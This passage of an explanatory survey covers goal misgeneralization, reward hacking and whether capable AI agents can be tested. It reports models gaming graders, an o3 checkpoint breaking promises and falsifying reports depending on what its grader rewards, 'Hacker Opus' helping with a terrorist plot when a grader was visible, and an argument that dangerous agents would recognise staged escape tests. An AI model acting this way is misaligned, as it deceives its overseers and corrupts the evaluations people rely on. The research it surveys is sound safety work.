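Whether an agent is competent can be a matter of judgement, so Langosco and colleagues also propose a formal test. It compares how well the agent's movements can be predicted by assuming that it pursues some goal or that it follows a fixed rule with no goal. In a small grid, they calculated a probability of over 99.9% that a policy heading for the goal's old location was pursuing a goal. The probability was about 7% for a policy that had memorised one route and moved randomly elsewhere. They acknowledge that the calculation quickly becomes intractable in large environments.

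An agent may lack experience of a state because it explored too little or because its training environment never contained that state. An agent that never enters a side room could do so if it explored more, and a novelty bonus can help with this. In CoinRun, no amount of exploration would have shown the agent a coin in the middle of a level, because the designers had not made such levels, so only adding them could have helped. Neither a novelty bonus nor new levels would correct a wrong reward, and more exploration may even help the agent find ways to exploit it.

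### Training on the levels where the agent does worst

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) studies how common the revealing levels have to be, using a true goal, such as "go to the cheese", and a proxy goal, such as "go to the corner". A level is called *distinguishing* if an agent can pursue the proxy goal perfectly and still fall well short on the true goal.

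Ordinary training maximises average reward over a fixed mixture of levels, and in practice it stops at a policy that is close to the best. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that if the share of levels that distinguish the proxy goal from the intended goal is no larger than the permitted shortfall in average reward, some policy within that shortfall pursues the proxy goal perfectly.

Suppose total reward lies between 0 and 1, training tolerates an average shortfall of up to 0.01, and 0.5% of training levels are distinguishing. A policy that ignores the cheese has an average shortfall of at most 0.005, within the tolerance. If 90% of levels are distinguishing once the agent is in use, and the policy loses more than 0.8 in each, its average shortfall is more than 0.72. The theorem shows that training may end with such a policy, but not how likely that is.

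Abdel Sadek and colleagues propose minimising worst-case regret instead. Regret is the gap between the best achievable reward in a level and the reward the current policy earns there. Another algorithm, the adversary, chooses the levels with the most regret for the agent to train on. A level with a regret of 0.8 then counts in full, even if it would normally come up once in a million episodes. A second theorem guarantees that any policy within 0.01 of the best under this objective is also within 0.01 of the best on every possible mixture of the levels.

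The theorem assumes an adversary that always finds the worst levels, which practical adversaries only approximate. Abdel Sadek and colleagues compared several methods in three maze tasks. With ordinary random sampling, agents needed about 10% of levels to be distinguishing to learn the true goal in two of the tasks, and about 1% in the third. The regret-based methods, which store levels with high estimated regret and train on them repeatedly, all succeeded with 1% distinguishing levels when the cheese was usually in the corner.

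The strongest version, ACCEL, also makes small random changes to the stored levels. When given the exact best reward for each level, it performed well in all three tasks at every nonzero share of distinguishing levels tested, down to one in 100,000. When there were no distinguishing levels, it could still succeed if its changes could create them.

In real tasks nobody knows the best achievable reward, so designers estimate it, often as the highest reward the agent has ever earned in that level. With this estimate, ACCEL did worse than random sampling on a task with keys and chests. The estimate was too low because an agent is unlikely to earn a high reward by chance when chests are scarce. An agent that had always failed in the twenty-door corridor would have an estimated regret of zero, so the adversary would gain nothing by choosing that level again. Regret-based training can make rare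 levels common, but it still depends on another way to find the reward in them.

It also needs the reward to be correct in those levels. Abdel Sadek and colleagues acknowledge that designers may specify the reward badly in such unusual cases.

### Simple policies come first

An agent may pursue a simpler goal for much of its training even when levels that distinguish that goal from the intended one are common. In *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026) trained agents on a simplified version of the cheese task, an open grid of 11 by 11 cells. The cheese was in the top left corner in some episodes and at a random position in the rest.

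In a typical run, the agent first moved up or left with equal probability, wherever the cheese was. Later it headed for the corner and took the cheese if the cheese was on the way. Finally it went straight to the cheese. Each policy lasted for a long time and then changed quickly, so a designer who stopped the run in the middle would have been left with an agent that headed for the corner.

Elliott and colleagues explain these stages with a theory of an idealised Bayesian learner. After n episodes, the learner favours the kind of policy with the smallest value of

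n × regret + λ × log n

where λ measures the policy's complexity. A simple policy with more regret can win at first, but the regret term grows faster, so a better and more complex policy eventually takes over. The change comes when n / log n equals the difference in complexity divided by the difference in regret.

Across 25 trained models, the average estimate of λ was 28 in the first stage, 126 in the second and 329 in the third, a difference of about 200 between the last two. If heading for the corner adds 0.01 to regret, the formula gives a change from the second stage to the third at about 250,000 episodes. If it adds 0.001, the change comes at about 3 million. When the reward is at most 1, a situation that comes up in one episode in a thousand adds at most 0.001 to regret, so the simple policy lasts longer when the situations that reveal its flaw are rarer.

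These figures show how the formula behaves, but they do not predict training times because nobody has yet worked out how the idealised learner relates to ordinary gradient training. The experiments do support the theory's qualitative prediction that estimated complexity rises sharply when regret falls.

The agent's horizon matters too. Wasting ten steps reduces the discounted reward by about 26% with a discount factor of 0.97 but by about 10% with 0.99, so a far-sighted agent loses less by going to the corner. In the experiments, agents with higher discount factors took longer to move from the first policy to the second, and some never adopted the second.

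### Goals that persist from earlier training

Modern systems go through several stages of training, so the final stage alone may not explain their behaviour in new situations. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, tested this with agents that navigate mazes to reach an object of a particular colour and shape. Twelve agents trained on one object, and another 96 trained on one and then a second. Each stage lasted 3 million steps.

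Brown and Young then placed each agent in mazes with two objects and recorded which one it reached first. They ran 100 episodes for each of 276 pairs, which included objects with a new colour or shape. They gave every object a score for each agent, using the Elo method used to rank chess players, and tested whether the scores predicted choices in pairs they had left out. The scores identified the more popular object 89.73% of the time. The agents' choices were therefore fairly consistent, even though training had never required them to choose between such objects.

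Shape usually influenced the choices more than colour. Preferences from the first stage persisted after the second, even for features that the second stage did not reward. If the two goals shared a feature, the agent valued that feature more and learned less about the new feature. Swapping the order of the stages could then change the final preferences considerably.

Brown and Young also built a model with a few parameters that predicts an agent's preferences from its training history. Fitted to a larger set of 298 agents, some of which had trained with distracting objects, it also predicted the effects of unfamiliar types of training. Such predictions would let designers anticipate behaviour in states that training never reached. The evidence so far comes from small networks in mazes with a few simple objects, where researchers can list all the relevant features in advance. In that setting,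 an early goal can affect behaviour long after the agent stops being rewarded for it.

### Agents that ask for help

An agent that recognised an unfamiliar state could ask for help before acting. Plaut and colleagues' guarantee for such an agent depends on a perfect measure of similarity between states. In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) tested whether an ordinary trained agent contains a usable substitute for that measure.

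Researchers trained an agent on the game CoinRun with the coin always at the far right, then tested it on 1,000 levels with the coin elsewhere. When the agent asked for help, an expert trained on levels like the test levels chose its next action. In one group of methods, the agent asked for help when it was uncertain which action to take. This improved its results even when it asked rarely, but it usually asked only after it had passed the coin and reached the far wall.

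Other methods detected unusual observations, either in the image or in the agent's internal representation of it. These did better, but only matched the much simpler method of asking for help at random moments. Trinh and colleagues suspect that random requests work well because many come early in the level, before the agent has made its mistake.

Trinh and colleagues trained two controllers on the test levels to find out what a good method could achieve. One received the raw image and asked for help 11.4% of the time when the coin was visible and never when it was not. The other received only the agent's internal representation. It asked 6.1% of the time when the coin was visible and 13.4% when it was not, mostly near ledges. They conclude that the agent's internal state does not seem to represent the coin at all. The agent could earn every reward during training without detecting the coin,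 so it did not need to encode it.

A method that relies on such an agent's own estimate of novelty may therefore miss the feature that matters. In the *CoinRun* paper, an agent that continued learning in the test levels without reward information turned back for the coin in a situation where the standard agent got stuck. Learning this way requires access to the new situation, but not to the correct reward there.

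### Separating the grader from the user

For a language model, an important proxy goal may be the approval of its grader, the automated process that scores its answers. Whenever the grader rewards what users and developers want, a model that seeks the grader's approval behaves the same as one that aims to help them. Training in more situations does not necessarily teach the model to help instead, because when the two aims conflict during training, the reward favours seeking approval.

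Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, separated these motives by changing what a model had learned about its grader. They trained one copy of the model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos, describing a grader that prefers one coding style and users who prefer another. They trained a second copy on documents with the preferences swapped. None of the documents showed an AI following either preference. If each copy uses its grader's preferred style more than the other copy does, the grader has more influence on the model than the users do.

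The experiments need a conflict between the two authorities. In early experiments, the documents described only one authority, and models assumed that the others shared its preferences. Højmark and colleagues avoided describing the conflict in the prompt, because capable models can recognise such a prompt as a test. One model, for example, chose the users' preference because it reasoned that graders would reward that choice.

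The researchers first tried the method on three models they had trained to please the grader, users and OpenAI's leadership, respectively. It mostly identified the right authority, although the model trained to please users slightly favoured the grader in three of the four evaluations. They then applied it to four checkpoints saved during a training run of OpenAI's o3 that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. Across 14 coding evaluations, the grader's influence on coding style grew during the run, while results for conflicts that did not involve the grader changed little.

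The experiments also tested honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, and was then given a coding task that it could complete only with that tool. One set of documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task and leaders who want honesty, and the other set swapped these preferences.

| Checkpoint | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded finishing | Broke it when the grader rewarded honesty | Difference |
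|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late checkpoint was therefore honest mainly when it had learned that the grader rewards honesty. Testing it only in that condition would have made it look reliable. A second task, which tempted the model to falsify a report, produced similar results.

The results come from one training run and mostly short coding tasks. Højmark and colleagues found that differences in model ability or reasoning length did not adequately explain the trend. But they had to adjust the documents extensively to get reliable results, so if a new model showed no effect, the method might only have failed. Models may also become able to recognise that someone has altered their beliefs.

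### Can anyone test a long-horizon planner?

Michael Cohen, who co-wrote the destruction theorem, argues that testing cannot settle whether the most capable planning agents are safe. In *Regulating advanced artificial agents* (*Science*, 2024), Cohen, Kolt and colleagues define a long-term planning agent as an algorithm that produces plans and prefers those it expects to serve a given goal better over a long horizon. They write that an agent trained to maximise reward has a strong incentive to remove people from control if those people might withhold the reward. They conclude that developers should not be allowed to build sufficiently capable long-term planning agents.

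The case against testing is that both ways of finding out whether an agent would escape human control have a problem. Giving the agent a real opportunity is unsafe because it might succeed. If the opportunity is staged, an agent that recognises the staging will behave well so that it gets deployed, as Cohen said in an interview with the Center for AI Policy. Staged tests could therefore work for years on weaker systems and then stop working, and their earlier success would be no evidence about agents that can recognise the staging.

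Passing a test is weaker evidence of safety if a dangerous agent can recognise the test. Suppose there is a 10% chance that an agent would escape if it could, and that a safe agent always passes. If a dangerous agent mistakes the test for a real chance to escape 90% of the time, a pass lowers the chance that the agent is dangerous to about 1%. If it is fooled half the time, a pass lowers the chance only to about 5%. If it is never fooled, the chance stays at 10%, however many tests the agent passes. We cannot tell from the passes which case applies, because a safe agent and a dangerous one that recognises every test would both pass every time.

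The argument is strongest for agents that care about what happens after the test. Cohen has proposed an agent that works in a sealed room and values only the reward it earns before the door opens. This agent would gain nothing from passing a test to get deployed, but Cohen acknowledges that its isolation would make it inconvenient for some economic uses.

The experiments in this section weaken the argument in some cases. The CoinRun agents did not hide anything, so moving the coin was enough to expose the problem. Regret-based training can search automatically for situations that expose such problems, when a simulator can produce them. It does not solve the problem if an agent can tell the simulator from the real world, because the agent could behave well in every simulated level and differently outside.

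Højmark and colleagues' method addresses the dilemma more directly. A model can do no harm by choosing between single and double quotation marks, but its choice can still show whose preferences it follows. A failed test is also informative in a way that a pass may not be. The late o3 checkpoint broke its promise in 87% of attempts under one set of beliefs, and that result would not be reassuring even if the model had recognised the test. But the method measures deference to a grader, and a model's response to coding rules is only indirect evidence about whether it would try to escape control.

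*AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (2025) accepts that tests will probably become uninformative if their designers ignore the possibility that an AI will behave strategically. It proposes using game theory to design tests and to check the reasoning behind safety claims. For a staged escape, this would mean working out what a dangerous agent would do if it suspected a test, and whether any test could make it behave differently from a safe agent. Højmark and colleagues try to create such a difference by changing what models believe. They report that models recall the invented documents less reliably in complex environments, which may limit the method for agents with long horizons.

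## Tests of released models in unfamiliar games

Most agents in the previous section met new situations inside games they had trained on for millions of steps. Researchers also test finished language models in games the models have never seen. The models get no further training, so they have to explore, work out the rules and use them within a single run of play. The best-known such test is ARC-AGI-3, which the nonprofit ARC Prize Foundation released on 25 March 2026. The best models scored below 1% at launch and 100% by November, but the results depend heavily on the software that carries a model's memory from one move to the next.

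### Games without instructions

ARC Prize's technical paper, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), describes 135 turn-based games, 25 of them public. Each has several levels on a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells. At every turn the agent sees the grid and presses one of a few keys, selects a cell or, in some games, undoes its last action. The prompt instructs a model to win the game but doesn't explain how the game works or what counts as winning. The games contain no letters, numbers or cultural symbols such as green for "go".

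An agent therefore has to explore to find out what its actions do, turn what it sees into rules that predict the next screen, work out which state counts as a win, and plan a route there. The first level is an easy tutorial, but the designers rejected any later level that random play would solve more than once in 10,000 attempts. This makes random play a poor guide to the best action, unlike in most of the older benchmarks with a short effective horizon.

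### How the scoring works

ARC Prize scores efficiency as well as success. For each completed level, it divides the human baseline number of actions by the agent's number and squares the result. If the human baseline is 10 actions, an agent that takes 10 scores 100%, one that takes 20 scores 25% and one that takes 100 scores 1%. Only moves in the game count, so longer reasoning between moves doesn't lower a model's score. A level can earn at most 115%, a game at most 100%, and later levels carry more weight.

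The 1% level score in the example should not occur in official runs, because ARC Prize stops an agent at five times the human baseline, which is 50 actions in this case. A completed level earns at least 4% and an unfinished level scores zero, so an overall score below 1% means that the agent left most levels unfinished.

Accounts of the human baseline differ because ARC Prize changed it in April 2026. It was originally the second-best of about ten members of the public who played each game for the first time. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* explains that one player's lucky early choice could then set the baseline at an unreasonably low number of actions. The baseline is now the median of the players who completed each level, or the slower of the middle two if their number is even. The change raised scores by about half a percentage point.

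The 100% human score that ARC Prize announced at launch means that at least two testers finished each game, not that the average person would score 100%. In the 25 public games, testers completed every level in 145 of 342 attempts, or 42%. OpenAI estimated the average tester's score on those games at 48%.

### From below 1% to 100%

A model's *harness* is the software that feeds it observations and carries its memory between steps. ARC Prize uses two harnesses. The standard harness is the same for every company's models and keeps only the notes that a model selects to carry forward. The provider adapter uses the company's own memory features, which keep the model's private reasoning between moves and summarise the conversation when it gets too long, a step known as compaction.

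The table gives scores on the semi-private games, which ARC Prize shows to models but does not publish.

| Model | Date in 2026 | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March | 0.50% | not reported |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.8% | not reported |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | 30.2% | not reported |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | October | 49.8% | 97.5% |
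| Claude Fable 5.2 | November | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | November | not reported | 99.1% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | 70.3% | 100% |

The November scores in the last column are from ARC Prize's *Results* page, which lists one score per model without naming the harness. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026), a news report on results ARC Prize released on 4 December, gives the standard-harness scores from October onwards and confirms that GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon got their higher scores with the adapter. It also gives 81.2% as the best standard-harness score. If that is right, the higher scores of Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4 Carbon must also come from the adapter.

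Comparisons across the two columns can mislead. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* notes that many reports, including TNW's own, compared GPT-6 Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, although the two models had different harnesses. Under the same harness, Sol scored 7.8% and Astra scored 62.7%.

Smaller and open models still score far lower on the same results page. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 5.8% in October, Claude Haiku 5.5 2.8%, Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small 2.6% and Meta's Muse Spark Open 0.4%. The harness behind these scores is unknown, so poor memory may account for part of the gap. Software built for the games can also compensate for much of a model's weakness. The research group Tufa Labs won ARC Prize's open-source competition with 72.56%, according to Faisal. ARC Prize (2026) also placed the group first in a mid-competition round that closed on 30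 June, for a small open model that played by writing and running Python programs.

### Keeping memory between moves

OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) tested the effect of memory directly. The official harness of the time discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every action. The model could see its past moves and short notes, but not the plans behind them, and the oldest moves disappeared as the record grew, so it had to work out the game again at each turn. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and turned on compaction, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote about a sixth as much text.

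ARC Prize replied that shared settings make comparisons between companies fair. The Decoder reported a dispute over whether ARC Prize had tested Sol through an older interface that lacked features Anthropic's interface already had. If it had, some of Opus 5's lead over Sol in July may have come from better memory.

The effect was even clearer with GPT-6 Astra. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports scores at six levels of reasoning effort, ranging from 17.5% to 62.7% in the standard harness and from 96.7% to 99.9% with the adapter. Astra did much better with its memory intact and reasoning effort set to "none" than with only its notes and maximum effort. The adapter runs were also faster and used fewer tokens. But memory does not explain the whole rise since March, because Astra also scored far higher than earlier models in the standard harness.

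Better memory makes it harder to check what a model has learned. The notes in the standard harness are readable, but the reasoning that the adapter preserves is hidden from ARC Prize. Its testers can therefore see Astra's actions but only some of the reasons for them.

### Writing down the rules

Memory helps only if the model has something useful to remember. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examined 160 runs by two models that had both scored below 1%. The most common failure was noticing an action's effect without turning it into a rule. In one game, Opus 4.7 saw by its fourth step that one key rotated a container and by its sixth that another poured paint, but it never concluded that it should rotate the container before pouring.

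Models also mistook new games for familiar ones. GPT-5.5 treated a game about combining keys as Breakout and wasted actions testing that idea. In another game, Opus 4.7 finished the first level in 37 actions while wrongly assuming that clicking teleported its character. The mistake did not matter until the second level, which required pushing objects and matching shapes, and the model never recovered. Its success on the first level fitted more than one explanation, and the model kept the wrong one, as agents did in CoinRun when the coin was at the end of every level.

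Astra's notes were much more precise. It invented a compact shorthand that recorded where objects were, what each control did, and the order of planned moves. One entry recorded the turn number, the player's coordinates and direction, and that the player was carrying nothing. In a separate test where Astra could run code, it wrote a program to find routes through a maze, extended it to handle combat and moving guards, and checked its predictions against what happened.

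Other researchers built harnesses that require this way of working. Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, had models write each game's rules as a program, test it against the record of play and use it to plan. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 95.35% on the public games this way, compared with 13.3% in the standard harness. The researchers reran games with scores below 80 at higher effort and kept the better result, which somewhat inflates the 95.35% figure.

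E3 and R-max also plan inside a learned model, but they learn that model one state-action pair at a time. An agent that writes down a rule such as "this key rotates the object" after one or two presses can apply it at every position on the grid.

### Exploration within a single context

A language model's *context* is the text it uses to generate its next token. In ARC-AGI-3, the model learns only through its context. Its weights stay the same, so it keeps nothing after the game unless someone saves its notes. Reinforcement learning on sampled attempts, by contrast, changes the weights and may need thousands of attempts at similar tasks.

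PPO had up to five million steps to solve each environment in BRIDGE, while a person typically needs between a few and several dozen actions to finish an ARC-AGI-3 level. With the adapter and maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient than AI even after models could finish the games.

Strong prior knowledge makes such speed possible. Suppose a level takes 50 presses on five keys, which allows about 10³⁵ sequences. If a model can come up with 1,000 plausible sets of rules, and each well-chosen action rules out half of those that remain, ten actions are enough to identify the right one. The model can then plan a solution without further trials. The number of trials needed for exploration therefore depends on how many sets of rules are plausible, not on how many sequences are possible.

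This works only if the right explanation is among those the model considers. The spring models often considered only wrong ones, and their knowledge of other games made this worse. The results therefore don't contradict the exponential lower bounds, which apply to agents that start with no useful knowledge. They show that current models start with enough knowledge of how simple games work to avoid the worst case.

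### How far the results carry over

The games are easier to explore than most real tasks in several ways. They are deterministic, so pressing a key once can show what it does in a given state. When outcomes are random, an agent may need thousands of tries to tell two similar actions apart. The goals are also fixed, and a person should be able to finish a game in about 20 minutes. ARC Prize notes that the games lack the complexity and open-endedness of the real world, and it doesn't regard a perfect score as proof of general intelligence.

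Companies may also have trained on similar games. The technical paper argues that they probably trained on tasks resembling the two earlier ARC tests, deliberately or not. When ARC Prize tested Gemini 3 on one of those tests, the model used the test's numbering of colours, which the prompt had not mentioned. A developer could likewise generate many imitation games. The private games are meant to be unlike the public ones, which makes memorising particular games less useful but does not prevent training on games of the same general kind. However, the paper's evidence concerns only the earlier tests, so it does not show that such training explains the 2026 scores.

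ARC Prize checks for overfitting by comparing scores on public and semi-private games, but its descriptions of the two sets conflict. The April paper describes the public games as materially easier, while the current testing policy describes them as harder. Until that is settled, the size of the gap in scores is weak evidence for or against overfitting. The policy also relies on single runs, so small differences between the leading models' scores mean little.

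### Longer games and simulated robots

Language models have also finished much longer games. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol completed Pokémon FireRed using only images of the screen. The game is old and widely documented, so the model probably already knew a lot about it. Sol also beat a randomised challenge in Slay the Spire 2, a game released after the model's knowledge cutoff. That is better evidence of learning during play, although the game is a sequel and the model may have known the original.

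Models look less capable in a robotics test from November 2026. *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark*, by Laurente-Ticong, reports that the testing company Artificial Analysis had nine language models control a simulated humanoid robot by writing code. Each model got five practice runs per task and could save instructions for itself before facing scenes with different layouts and lighting. GPT-6.2 Astra came first with 71.0 out of 100, and Claude Fable 5.2 was second with 57.5.

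All nine models got full marks for steering the robot through a warehouse without moving the packages. In 90 attempts at loading a dishwasher, they placed a total of five dishes in the rack, and no model put any laundry in the washing machine. The main problem was grasping, so the low scores reflect poor control of the robot's hands as well as any failure to learn from practice.

In a separate experiment, Artificial Analysis told the models that a dish was fragile, and seven of the nine, including Astra, still broke it at least once.

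## Records of laboratory training runs and what they leave unseen

The tests in games show how a finished model behaves. A company can also study the training run itself by storing every answer the model wrote and searching them for reward hacks, which earn reward in a way the designers did not intend. Finding no hacks is much weaker evidence than finding one. Its strength depends on how rare the behaviour was at the start, how strongly the reward favours it, how long the run lasted and how many of the answers anyone checked.

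### A shortcut that starts at one in a million

Suppose a model can either solve a programming task or take a shortcut that passes the tests without solving it. The shortcut earns 0.5 more reward on average, but before training the model takes it in only one answer in a million.

In its exact form, the *natural policy gradient* method multiplies the odds of one behaviour over another by e^(step size × reward difference) at each update. With a step size of 0.01 and a reward difference of 0.5, the multiplier is e^0.005, or about 1.005. The odds have to grow a millionfold before the shortcut is as likely as the other behaviour, which takes ln(1,000,000)/0.005, or about 2,760 updates. The table assumes that the model writes 1,000 answers per update.

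| Updates so far | Share of answers that take the shortcut | Chance that no answer has taken it yet |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.6 in a million | 88% |
| 200 | 2.7 in a million | 71% |
| 500 | 12 in a million | 11% |
| 1,000 | 148 in a million | almost 0 |
| 2,000 | 2.2% | almost 0 |
| 2,760 | 50% | almost 0 |
| 3,500 | 97.5% | almost 0 |

The shortcut has a 50% chance of appearing by about update 300. But an exact update uses the true average reward of every behaviour, including behaviours that no sampled answer showed, while a real run learns only from its samples. If the odds stay at one in a million until the shortcut first appears, it takes 1,000 updates on average to appear, and a run that stops after 500 has a 61% chance of leaving a record without it. Either way, the model from the stopped run can still take the shortcut.

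Reviewers are more likely to miss the shortcut if they read only part of the record. In the exact version, about 29 answers have taken the shortcut by update 1,000. Reviewers who read one answer in a hundred, and recognise every shortcut they read, still have about a 75% chance of seeing none. By that update the shortcut has become 148 times more common. If people then use the model 100 million times on such tasks, it will take the shortcut about 14,800 times.

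If no shortcuts appear in a million answers, one can usually conclude with 95% confidence that the rate is below three in a million. This assumes a constant rate. If the rate changes during training, the conclusion applies only to the average over the run. In this example, the rate at update 1,000 is five times the average up to that point. The company releases the last version of the model, so the rate at the end of training matters most.

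Making the shortcut rarer at the start helps little under this rule. If it begins at one in a billion, it still catches up after about 4,140 updates, only 50% more than in the earlier case.

### Why rare behaviours may spread much more slowly

Unlike the natural gradient, plain policy gradients such as GRPO do not correct for how rare a behaviour is. Geodesic, a group that studies how a model's starting point affects later training, uses a plain gradient in its toy models, so the gradient on a rare behaviour is close to zero, as in Huang and colleagues' construction.

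With the same step size and reward difference, a shortcut that starts at one in a million would need about 100 million plain updates to become as likely as the alternative. Step sizes in the two methods are not directly comparable, but the way the number of updates grows is. Starting a thousand times rarer adds about 1,380 updates under the natural gradient and multiplies the number of updates by roughly a thousand under the plain one.

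Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) fits an equation of the plain kind to real training runs. Reflection, a company that released its first open-weight language model, Beam, in November 2026, trained the model partly with GRPO. In its equation, the log-odds of a behaviour change at a rate of

2 × κη × g × π × (1 − π)

Here π is the share of answers that show the behaviour, g is how many standard deviations its reward lies above that of the alternatives, and κη is a learning constant that Reflection estimated from one completed run. A behaviour spreads if g is positive, fades if g is negative, and stays about as common as it was if g is near zero. According to the equation, a behaviour that starts in 1% of answers takes about eight times as long to reach 50% as one that starts in 10%, and a behaviour that starts in one answer in a million takes about 75,000 times as long.

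Reflection measures π and g before reinforcement learning begins, from a few dozen groups of scored answers. A matching equation for reward predicted the gains across 318 runs with a correlation of 0.79, compared with 0.46 for a forecast based only on the best answers the starting model could produce in several attempts. The equation for behaviours also predicted whether bad habits detected by an automated grader would grow or shrink when Reflection changed the reward. The company used these forecasts to suppress habits such as unnecessary formatting.

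This is useful evidence that selection during training follows regular laws, but it covers only behaviours common enough to count in advance. In a sample of 576 answers (36 groups of 16), a behaviour that occurs once in a million answers would be absent 99.94% of the time, so there would be no count of it to put into the equation.

### Starting points that delay a hack

A low starting probability can postpone a reward hack without preventing it. In another of Geodesic's toy models, an agent can fail a task, complete it faithfully or hack the grader. It can solve 80% of tasks, so faithful attempts earn 0.8 on average, while hacking always earns 1. Training leads to hacking if faithful attempts and hacking start out equally likely, but if hacking starts out much rarer, the agent learns the faithful strategy first.

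Once failures have almost disappeared, though, the model can raise its average reward only by hacking, and with enough further updates it starts to do so. A company that stopped the run during the faithful phase would have a record of steady improvement and very few hacks. In Geodesic's calculation with sampled answers, the outcome also depends on luck, because some runs from the same favourable starting point draw a hack early and reinforce it.

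The model also predicts that if two strategies earn exactly the same reward, the one that starts out more common gains an ever larger lead over the other. Geodesic applies this to motives. Two kinds of reasoning complete the training tasks equally well, but one leads to failure in unfamiliar situations. Runs that began with different mixtures of the two had indistinguishable success rates throughout training, but only the run that began with more of the good kind generalised well. Geodesic stresses that these toy models don't prove that language models behave this way.

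Evidence from real models suggests that a model's behaviour after reinforcement learning depends heavily on the model that training started from. An interpretability team at Google DeepMind found that most of Gemini's safety-relevant properties seem to come from pretraining and supervised fine-tuning (training on example answers), rather than from later stages such as reinforcement learning. The team warned that this may not hold for other model families or later versions of Gemini. Reflection also found that the fine-tuned model can be used to predict which alignment-relevant behaviours the final model will have, but that reinforcement learning can dramatically change how common they are.

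Both findings can be true. Under Reflection's equation, a property that the reward neither favours nor penalises stays at its starting level, so the DeepMind result is expected if most safety-relevant properties had little effect on Gemini's reward. The result would give no assurance about a property that did affect the reward, such as a willingness to exploit graders.

### Reward hacks that appeared during training

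Several parts of Beam's training rewarded the wrong thing. To teach the model to admit when it didn't know an answer, Reflection first used five grades, with confident correct answers graded highest and wrong answers lowest. A language model judged confidence from the wording, and Beam learned to exploit this. Reflection then switched to three grades, 1 for a correct answer, 0.5 for declining and 0 for a wrong answer, so that answering scores higher on average than declining only when the model has more than a 50% chance of being right. It also tightened the judge's instructions to penalise empty answers and answers that listed several possibilities.

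In another case, a program checked whether answers obeyed constraints such as a maximum length or a forbidden word. Training on that check alone led the model to satisfy the constraint without doing what the user had asked. Reflection added a judge to check that the answer addressed the request, and rewarded only answers that passed both checks.

Training for general helpfulness went wrong more visibly. A reward model compared Beam's answers with a fixed set of reference answers. In the first version, Beam's score on a separate automated test peaked early and then collapsed as Beam exploited the reward model. In the second, the score levelled off early. In the final version, which had a stronger judge and penalties for common ways of gaming it, the score improved throughout. Human raters preferred Beam to a competing model, GLM-5.2, in 56.3% of comparisons, close to the 56.5% that the automated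 test had predicted.

Reflection could recognise these failures because every two weeks it collected human ratings of answers from the latest versions of the model, and the training did not optimise for these ratings. The reward was rising, so a record of the reward alone would have looked like success. The company argues that only fresh ratings of this kind can reliably show when the reward has drifted away from what people prefer.

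The hacks that Reflection describes mostly produced worse answers. Anthropic has studied whether hacking during training can lead to more serious misconduct, with differing results. Its November 2025 paper by MacDiarmid and others found that models which learned to hack their rewards could become misaligned and behave badly in situations unrelated to the training tasks.

Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* describes a later Anthropic study, by Qi and others in August 2026, in which the damage was narrower. The researchers trained a version of Claude on the worst training environments they could find, including malformed and impossible tasks. The model, which they nicknamed Hacker Opus, cheated and gamed benchmarks in dozens of documented cases. On alignment tasks that involved no hacking, benchmarks or grading, it behaved no worse than the regular model, and it refused to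 help with a terrorist plot. But it would comply with such requests when it was told in the prompt that a grader would score the answer and the grader was clearly visible in the environment.

An evaluator who tested Hacker Opus only with ordinary requests would have missed this failure and concluded that the flawed environments had done no harm. The late o3 checkpoint that Højmark and colleagues tested had a similar weakness, because its honesty depended on what it believed its grader would reward.

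Tests of finished models can find hacking habits that survive training, but they can't show when those habits arose. The security company Gray Swan measured how often agents cheated across 25 scenarios, as reported in TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*. GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate of any model, 0.8%. Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 both cheated 4.1% of the time, and several other companies' models cheated more than 10% of the time. Gray Swan points out that agents meet such opportunities many times a day. At ten opportunities a day, a model with a 0.8% rate would cheat about once every 12 days, and one with a 4.1% rate about once every two and a half days.

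### Traits that spread without a reward

Some behaviours spread during training although the reward never refers to them, because they tend to occur in the same answers as something that earns reward. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, describe this with the Price equation, which biologists use to track inherited traits. For a trait that one can read off the text of an answer, the equation is:

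Change in how common the trait is = covariance between the trait and the factor by which training multiplies each answer's probability

Suppose 20% of answers flatter the user, and an update makes each of those answers 10% more likely and every other answer 2.5% less likely. Flattery then occurs in 22% of answers. This increase of 0.02 equals the covariance between whether an answer flatters and the relative change in its probability. The calculation is the same whether flattery caused the higher reward or only accompanied it. If no possible answer shows the trait, the covariance is zero and the trait can't spread.

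The same constraint matters when designers want a behaviour to spread. Reflection's fine-tuned model rarely declined to answer, so the company first trained it on examples, about two-thirds of which demonstrated declining, to give reinforcement learning enough instances of the behaviour to reinforce.

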